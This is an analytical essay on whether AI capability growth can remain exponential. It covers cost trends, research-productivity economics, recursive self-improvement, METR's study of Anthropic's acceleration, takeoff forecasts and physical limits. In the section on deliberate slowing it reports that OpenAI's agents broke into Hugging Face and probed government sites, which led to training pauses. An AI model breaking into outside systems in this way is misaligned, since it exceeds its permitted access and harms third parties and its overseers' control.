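In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027, partly because further reinforcement learning brings poor returns and longer thinking adds to the cost of every use. He also notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's charts leave out what agents cost to run. If an agent cost $5 for a job that takes a person one hour but $5,000 for a 100-hour job, its cost per hour of human work would have risen tenfold. The time horizon could then keep growing while agents became too expensive to use on the longest tasks.

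Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and estimates that it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a year later the $5,000 job would cost about $560. Epoch AI also considers Ord's data on reinforcement learning thin, and thinks developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3.

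Redwood Research compared agents' costs with the cost of human labour. The ratio of agent cost to human cost at each model's 50% horizon had not risen across successive leading models. When the analysis capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a task that takes a person ten times as long should also cost an agent more, so longer thinking is responsible for a gain only if the agent's cost rises relative to the person's.

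For the kind of task METR tests, this is good evidence that the past gains did not come from rising costs. It does not refute Ord's forecast, which also rests on the poor returns to further reinforcement learning. Even cheap tasks can strain the chip supply if people run enough of them, as the 2026 shortages suggest.

### Slowing by choice

Developers and governments could also slow progress deliberately. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

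OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated limits on the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but the only step both companies committed to was admitting outside evaluators, which doesn't in itself slow training.

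The measurements showed no slowdown by November, but they mostly covered models trained before the pauses. Short pauses would also be hard to detect. At four months per doubling, a two-week halt leaves the time horizon about 8% lower than it would have been, far less than METR's margin of error. If every leading developer halted for a year and nobody made up the lost time afterwards, the time horizon would be three doublings lower, or one eighth of what it would have been.

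## Are the ideas behind new S-curves getting harder to find?

In most fields that economists have measured, each percentage gain takes more research than the last. This doesn't have to end exponential growth, because research effort can grow too, and in AI it has grown very fast. But the faster research effort has been growing, the more abruptly progress would slow if that growth stopped.

### How research produces ideas

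The standard equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation economists now use, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort over one year would speed up research only about 30 times, which puts λ at about 0.74.

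The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, as calculus helped physicists, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

Earlier models set φ to 1, which makes the growth rate of A depend only on the number of researchers, so that a larger research staff means permanently faster growth. Jones rejected them because the record of the industrialised countries shows no such effect. If φ is below 1, this is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, with compute in place of researchers and β in place of 1 − φ. As in their model, steady growth then requires growing effort:

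growth rate of A = λ/(1−φ) × growth rate of L

The table shows what this implies for different values of φ if λ is 1 and A doubles at regular intervals.

| φ | Researchers needed for each further doubling | Researchers after ten doublings | Growth if their number never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no more than before | 1× | exponential |
| 0.8 | 1.15× | 4× | fifth power of time |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 32× | quadratic |
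| 0 | 2× | 1,024× | linear |
| −1 | 4× | about 1,000,000× | square root of time |

A fixed number of researchers would keep making progress in every row, but only in the first would the progress be exponential.

The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because education levels rose, the economy made better use of people's talents, and a larger share of the world's people went into research. None of these trends can continue indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly. Talented people who have so far had no chance to do research could prevent this, as could AI systems that do research.

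### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers behind it. It estimated that number by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not be counted as more research.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to sustain that growth. By the paper's measure, each researcher's productivity had fallen 18-fold.

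The number of researchers grew much more slowly than transistor counts, doubling just over four times while transistor counts doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore took only about 15% more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that the extra effort is unsurprising, because engineers were doubling a density already tens of millions of times that of the early 1970s.

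Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell for several crops. In medicine, measured by the years of life gained from lower death rates, it fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers. For the American economy, it fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. If the economy's productivity grows by 1.8% a year, it doubles in 39 years, and research effort has to double three times in that period. That implies a φ of about −2, far lower than for chips.

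### What counts as one idea?

The main criticism is that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises transistor counts by a fixed percentage, which gives an 18-fold fall in research productivity. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows what happens if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, so under this definition the same data give a rise in research productivity of about 64,000-fold.

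Bloom and colleagues had conceded the point in their paper, writing that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the right question for a succession of S-curves, because whether exponential progress can continue depends on how much research effort the next doubling takes. For chips, that effort increased, but this doesn't show that engineers were running out of ideas in the everyday sense.

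The criticism weakens the other cases more. Crop yields have risen by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage. If a yield climbs from 100 to 200 by 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1%, so the measure would show productivity halving even if the same people did equally useful work throughout. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life instead of using percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues object that results in different units cannot support a general claim about ideas.

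The count of researchers is uncertain too. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors cuts the 18-fold rise to eightfold. Nintil points out that including Intel lowers the productivity figures, and asks whether some companies got worse at research. Guzey and colleagues turn the rise into a fall by also assuming less talented staff and slower companies, though they think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for a doubling stayed constant.

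Another problem with using Moore's law here is that it follows only one technology. Diminishing returns are expected within one S-curve, and an economist in 1920 might have found them in mechanical calculators just before relays and vacuum tubes arrived. Bloom himself has said that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones open up to compensate. The figures for the whole economy therefore matter more than the chip figures.

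These estimates rest on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. TFP reflects recessions, management and much else as well as new ideas. In America it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used patents instead and found that companies were getting more of them for each unit of research. Company growth, however, had declined once patents were taken into account. But a patent can cover anything from a new kind of transistor to a slightly better hinge, so more patents need not mean more ideas of the size that starts an S-curve.

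### Productivity that grows in a straight line

Perhaps productivity never grew exponentially in the first place. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compares two models of TFP:

- exponential: next year's level = this year's level × (1 + g)
- additive: next year's level = this year's level + b

In the additive model TFP never stops rising, but its growth rate approaches zero, as it does when equal S-curves arrive at equal intervals.

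Philippon finds that the additive model fits better across countries and periods. In one comparison, reproduced in the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, he fitted an exponential to American TFP from 1947 to 1983. Extended to 2019, the curve rose far above the actual figures, which stayed close to a straight line. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeated the test with a statistical method that started out favouring the exponential model, and the American data still supported the additive one. Professional forecasters' predictions also matched the additive model better.

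*Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* replies that exponentials do better over longer periods if the comparison is fair. It attributes the straight line's recent success mostly to the assumptions about random errors, not to the trend itself. To fit several centuries, Philippon's additive model also needs the yearly gains to jump around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A chain of ever steeper straight lines can approximate an exponential, just as a chain of ever taller S-curves can. Three jumps in nearly four centuries are too few to tell whether another is due.

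Researchers' productivity also falls under the additive model. American research effort has grown many times over since 1930, so if TFP rose by the same amount each year, the average researcher must have contributed less and less to that rise.

Linear TFP growth is weak evidence about language models, though, because one technology can improve exponentially while the economy's TFP rises by a constant amount each year. Moore's law held for decades during the most recent period of linear growth that Philippon identifies.

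### Combining old ideas

The optimistic case starts with combining ideas. In Weitzman (1998), *Recombinant Growth*, new ideas come from pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs: 45 for ten ideas, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Each successful pairing adds an idea that can be paired with the others, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than any research staff could.

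In *Recombinant Growth*, the ultimate limit to growth is people's capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones, which takes money and time.

How much does testing more combinations help? Suppose most are poor and a few are good, with scores following an exponential distribution whose average is 1. The best of N attempts then scores about

ln N + 0.58

That is 7.5 for a thousand attempts and 14.4 for a million. So when the number of tests grows exponentially, the best result improves only linearly. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows how combinations can restore exponential growth, because n ingredients make 2^n possible recipes. The logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n, so the best recipe improves exponentially if the number of ingredients grows exponentially. But this assumes that people can evaluate every recipe, and a hundred ingredients already make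 about 10^30. In AI, where a serious test may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

### From video games to language models

AI researchers can use advances from neighbouring fields. The chips that train language models descend from graphics cards for video games. To draw a scene, a computer must repeat the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels, so companies such as Nvidia built chips that did many of these calculations at once. Sales to gamers funded the development of these chips. A neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic repeated many times, so the same hardware suits it.

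In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming cards in less than a week. AlexNet won the field's main contest by a wide margin, and other researchers switched to neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Google designed the Transformer for machine translation. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words at once during training and so uses much more of a parallel chip's capacity. Language models combined that design with a type of chip first developed for games.

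Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but they had largely lacked computing power and data. When another industry supplied the computing power, an idea that had looked exhausted began a new S-curve. A measure of AI researchers' productivity would include the whole gain, even though part of it came from outside their field. No one could have planned this spillover, and the next may need to come from somewhere else, since AI companies now pay for much of the chip development.

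### Is the field using up its variety?

Neural networks survived because a minority kept working on them after most of the field had moved on. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) fear that today's field leaves less room for such minorities. Their study, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. AI's share of publications rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and 54% of the moves they recorded between AI, systems research and theory ended in AI.

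Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas. They counted a noun as an active idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The number of active ideas followed an S-curve after each breakthrough. AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models each raised the ceiling, but the number later fell slightly below it after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. For language models, the curve has begun to bend down before reaching the new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues consider the period since 2022 too short for a firm conclusion.

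Counting nouns is a crude way to measure ideas. Researchers who settle on common terms will use fewer nouns even if their methods keep improving, and AI companies keep much of their best work out of journals. METR's time horizon also grew faster after 2024, while the noun count was starting to fall. The concentration of researchers is better established, and it would matter most if the next major method has to come from outside the current approach.

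Evidence from other sciences is mixed on whether AI widens the range of research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by almost 5%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The study found that basic research shifted towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

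### Research effort in AI

AI companies have so far met rising difficulty with more effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs.

It also proposes measuring research productivity by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the λ/(1−φ) in Jones's equation. Research effort combines people and compute, each weighted by its share of spending. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year, compute grows fourfold, and salaries make up a third of spending, effort grows about 3.4-fold a year. With Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, the ratio is ln 10 / ln 3.4, or about 1.9.

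| | Long-run growth in output for each 1% growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 4.8% |
| AI training efficiency | 1.9% (0.6% to 3.2%) |
| US productivity | 0.3% |

The range for AI comes from the ends of Epoch AI's interval, twofold and 50-fold. The comparison is rough, because effort in the AI row includes compute and the formula assumes both growth rates have been steady for a long time. Still, AI research probably faces steeper diminishing returns than chip design did, but gentler ones than the economy as a whole.

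How quickly progress would slow does not depend on the disputed efficiency figure. If research effort had been growing at a steady rate g and then stayed constant, the equation gives

growth rate after t years = starting growth rate / (1 + λ × g × t)

The growth rate halves after 1/(λ × g) years. For chips, where effort grew by about 7% a year, this would have taken 15 years if λ is 1. For AI, where g is about 1.23 (the natural logarithm of 3.4), it would take 10 months if λ is 1, or 13 months if λ is 0.74. The equation smooths over the separate S-curves, so a new method could interrupt the decline. But a field whose effort more than triples each year depends heavily on that growth.

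Hiring cannot supply the extra research effort for long. If the leading companies employed 10,000 people and that number kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would pass six million within seven years. After that, the extra effort would have to come from compute or from AI systems that do the research.

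## Could AI research done by AI keep new S-curves coming?

AI systems could keep new S-curves coming for a time, because better models speed up the research that produces better models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement, and a weaker version of it is already running inside AI companies. Nobody has shown that the weaker version is strong enough to sustain itself, and even a self-sustaining loop would eventually level off.

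### How strong the feedback has to be

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for this loop:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into research. Growth is exponential if r is 1, slower if r is below 1, and faster if r is above 1, as with φ in the idea-production equation when the number of researchers is fixed.

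Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many years capability takes to reach a given multiple of its starting level if the first doubling takes one year.

| Feedback | 2× | 4× | 32× | 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 74.8 |
| r = 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| r = 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and the tenth takes 23 years. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into 3.4 years. At that point the formula gives infinite capability, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since the equation will stop describing reality some time before then.

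Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. A then grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, so log A grows exponentially, but A remains finite at all times.

### The length of one cycle

Ord's main objection to singularities is that real feedback comes in steps, because a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of each step the generation time. If capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level, the successive levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is explosive, but capability is still finite after any number of generations. In the continuous version of the rule, dA/dt = A², capability reaches infinity within one generation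 time.

When growth comes in steps, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, and so on, which leads to a singularity after four years.

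Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink this far. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but developing a better pre-training method takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The faster kinds of work soon run out of improvements if everything else stays the same. Suppose a cycle takes six months, including a three-month training run that AI can't shorten. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the cycle would still take three months, so progress could at most double in speed unless each cycle also brought a larger gain.

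He therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through four phases. It starts out exponential at the pace of human research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. A forecaster who extended the curve from the second phase would wrongly predict a singularity.

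As in any S-curve, growth levels off when a drag that was negligible at first catches up with the feedback. Ord writes the full equation as dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where f is the feedback and g is the drag. Growth could stop far below any physical limit, because the best possible silicon chip or neural network may be much worse than the best possible computer or program. To keep new S-curves coming, AI systems would have to improve silicon chips or neural networks and also invent replacements for them.

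Measurements over a short period can't show which path AI is on. If a model's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that pace, growth would be faster than exponential, but there would still be no singularity.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a study METR published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to Zvi, who quotes the study at length, the material they could examine included benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, records of algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

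METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

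Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

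Unreleased models also matter a great deal. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph, and a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the data well. One unusually good model could cause a jump, whereas a feedback loop should make the whole line steeper.

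METR, which had Anthropic's internal compute figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's speed-up. Training compute still contributed to its progress.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the benchmark result. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

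Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, even though coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

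Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster too. Readers can replot the benchmark scores, as dprkay did, but they have to trust METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR took no payment for the study, but it depends on AI companies for access.

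A rough comparison with METR's time horizon suggests caution. On dprkay's reading of the graph, AECI scores now rise by about 29 points a year. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If an AECI point is worth the same as an ECI point, the horizon of Anthropic's models should double about every two months, but METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. Unreleased models could explain part of the difference. AECI could also exaggerate progress, since it covers tasks that are easy to check.

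### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His estimate comes from a model, and he accepts that better data could change it. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can check unlimited practice problems, but doubts that this will spread to everything else without a major conceptual breakthrough.

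A simple amplifier shows what such a ratio could mean. Suppose each improvement that people make lets AI add a further fraction g of that improvement. AI's contribution then makes a still smaller one possible, and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At g = 1, the sum grows without limit, so the loop can continue without people. If the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach g = 1, g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI increases progress by 11 to 25%.

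METR's figures imply a stronger loop than Naam's. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, measured in logarithms, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That puts g at roughly 0.4, so the loop would need to be about two and a half times stronger to reach the threshold. At the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic's pace is only 1.3 times the historical rate, the same calculation gives a g of 0.19, which is within Naam's range. Naam's model may define strength differently, so this comparison is approximate. Both sets of figures put the loop below the threshold at present, but neither shows whether g will rise or fall as models improve.

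*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, was also published in September. Its ratio for research productivity came to about 1.9 for AI training, on the figures in the previous section. Ord's analysis connects this ratio to the feedback strength r. If AI does all the research, then

research labour = chips × efficiency of the software

Better software therefore adds researchers without adding chips. In the idea-production equation, this makes r greater than 1 whenever the ratio is greater than 1. With a ratio of 1.9, no duplication of work and a fixed number of chips, r is 1.47, and each doubling of efficiency takes 28% less time than the last.

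But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and in the estimate of 1.9, compute made up two-thirds of the research effort. If better software adds only labour and experiments need as much compute as before, the effective ratio falls to a third of 1.9, or 0.63. Then r is 0.81, each doubling takes 14% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows. If better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, the full ratio of 1.9 applies, which can support an explosion.

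Naam remained sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence after METR's study. On 21 November Naam acknowledged the study's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, but called it irresponsible of the company to have METR redact the most compelling evidence. Cunningham and colleagues do not appear to have revised their analysis since the study came out.

### Experiments, slow feedback and automated tasks

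The two values of r depend on the bottleneck in compute for experiments. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers overnight, they would all have to share the same chips. Small tests would not fully solve this problem, because they can miss methods as important as the Transformer.

AI researchers could respond by choosing experiments more carefully, finding mistakes before a run starts, and stopping bad runs early. These savings have some limit, but nobody knows where it is. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experimental compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

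Another obstacle is work without quick feedback, such as choosing a research direction. Ord notes that performance on such work might level off even with unlimited compute. In that case, AI research could rapidly improve the skills that computers can check while people still had to make the decisions that start a new S-curve.

AI that usually succeeds at short tasks can still fail often at projects that require many of them. In the OpenAI data that Naam cites, models succeeded without help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent would complete a project of 20 such tasks only 5% of the time, assuming every task had to succeed and failures were independent. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

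The loop can speed up research without being fully autonomous. People can correct an agent after each task, so a failure sets the work back much less. Anthropic told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But as long as people have to check the work, the generation time can't be shorter than the time checking takes.

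Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objects more broadly that automating tasks does not automate progress. As with Jones's weak links, the tasks that AI speeds up may not be the ones holding research back. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. Employees reported working up to 12 times as fast, and the company merged eight times as much code, but METR's estimates imply that AI progress was only about 1.7 times as fast. These numbers cover different periods and measure different things, so the exact ratios between them mean little.

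Narayanan's point is a good reason not to infer an explosion from the amount of code AI writes. It is weaker against METR's main result, which measures the models the research produced rather than the tasks that went into it. Defenders of the loop can also reply that AI will eventually take over the remaining weak links.

The evidence does not show that AI can invent methods as important as reasoning models. McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI may therefore be helping Anthropic climb the current S-curve faster without bringing the next one any closer. If the current methods had four years of progress left at the old pace, doubling the pace would bring the plateau in two years, unless AI also helped find something new.

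### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast five days after METR's study came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They consider this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

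The forecast relies on METR's estimates and assumes that developers and governments do not substantially slow AI development on purpose. Lifland and colleagues take the doubled pace and AI's 80% share to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

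Their views have changed a lot during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an earlier milestone would arrive: AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than he had expected. Before METR's November study, he gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group.

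By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, would mean that coding is fully automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so a factor of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, 5 and 9.

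Exponential forecasts of this kind are sensitive to small errors in their starting values. Applied to research as a whole, METR's central estimate implies that AI multiplies the speed of research by about 1.7, and the low end of its range implies about 1.2. The increase over normal speed is roughly three times as large in the first case as in the second, a difference of more than one and a half doublings. If this increase doubled every six months, the uncertainty in its starting value alone would shift the forecast by about ten months.

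Others who take the loop seriously are less certain about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones reports that Cotra said some of the evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but that she also called for much more and better evidence.

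Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of the acceleration. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. These times would help show whether AI is shortening the whole cycle from one model to the next or only some tasks within it.

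## What limits do physics and the light cone set on growth?

Physics makes endless exponential growth impossible, and fast growth would reach the limits within decades. If the power used by data centres doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in 53 years. These limits barely help forecast the next decade, though, because money, chips and power stations will probably run short first.

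### Why every exponential is temporary

Growth of any kind uses something up, such as energy, raw materials, or waste that people can still eliminate. Growth compounds while supplies are plentiful, but each further gain is harder to achieve as they run out. A new method can open up another supply and start another S-curve, but only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach. People who make this argument sometimes put the boundary at the Hubble volume, the region of space outside which galaxies recede from us faster than light. Since its contents are finite, they conclude that the S-curves must run out too. On this view, every exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and a forecast that leaves out the end is incomplete.

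Defenders of exponential forecasts reply that a model that covers only a limited range need not include the ceiling. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. That formula works well for small stretches, and adding a guessed breaking point could make it less accurate. A guessed ceiling can make a growth forecast less accurate in the same way, as it did when Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to METR's data.

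The comparison with springs is imperfect because a spring stays within its safe range unless someone pulls harder, whereas an exponential leaves its range simply by continuing. Even a much higher ceiling delays this only a little. A forecaster who leaves out the ceiling should therefore at least give a date after which the forecast no longer applies, and can use physical limits to work out the latest possible date.

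### How many doublings of power are left?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That was 17% more than the year before. The number of doublings until they use a given power P is

n = log₂(P / 55 GW)

At 17% growth a year, each doubling takes 4.4 years. The table's figures for the power of sunlight and starlight come from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021).

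| Power source | Watts | Doublings from 2025 (years at one doubling a year) | Years at 17% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the energy people use today | 1.8 × 10^13 | 8 | 37 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 22 | 96 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 53 | 233 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 89 | 394 |
| All the stars that light from Earth can still reach | 4 × 10^46 | 119 | 526 |

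The 17% covers all data centres, including many that do little AI work. One doubling a year is closer to what AI would need if its recent growth continued. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If their energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics chips, the power they need grows 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, by about 2034 data centres would need as much energy as all of humanity uses today.

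Thomas Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, has made similar calculations for total human energy use, which has typically grown by 2–3% a year. Growth of 2.3% a year means a tenfold increase per century. At that rate, starting from today's 18 terawatts, it would take just over 400 years for energy use to exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 1,300 years to exceed the Sun's whole output.

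Heat would become a problem even if the energy came from fusion or some other new source. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* gives Murphy's result that the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. A rough calculation gives the same date. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero. Warming the surface from its average of 288 kelvin (15°C) to 373 kelvin (100°C) therefore takes

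(373 / 288)⁴ ≈ 2.8

times as much heat as the Earth receives now. It absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so people would have to add 1.8 times that, or 2.2 × 10^17 watts. This is about 12,000 times today's energy use, and tenfold growth per century gets there in 408 years.

Data centres alone would reach that level after 22 doublings. By the same formula, which ignores clouds and other feedbacks, they would warm the planet by 1°C after about 15 doublings. Solar panels avoid most of this heating, since much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. But they can't collect more sunlight than reaches the Earth, so growth beyond that limit would have to take place in space.

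Murphy expects trouble much sooner than 400 years from now. According to *The outer limits* (2022), he thinks that nobody can be certain of an unavoidable crisis this century, but that the present course cannot continue much longer. This judgement about resources on Earth is much less certain than the calculation about heat.

### Why expansion into space cannot keep growth exponential

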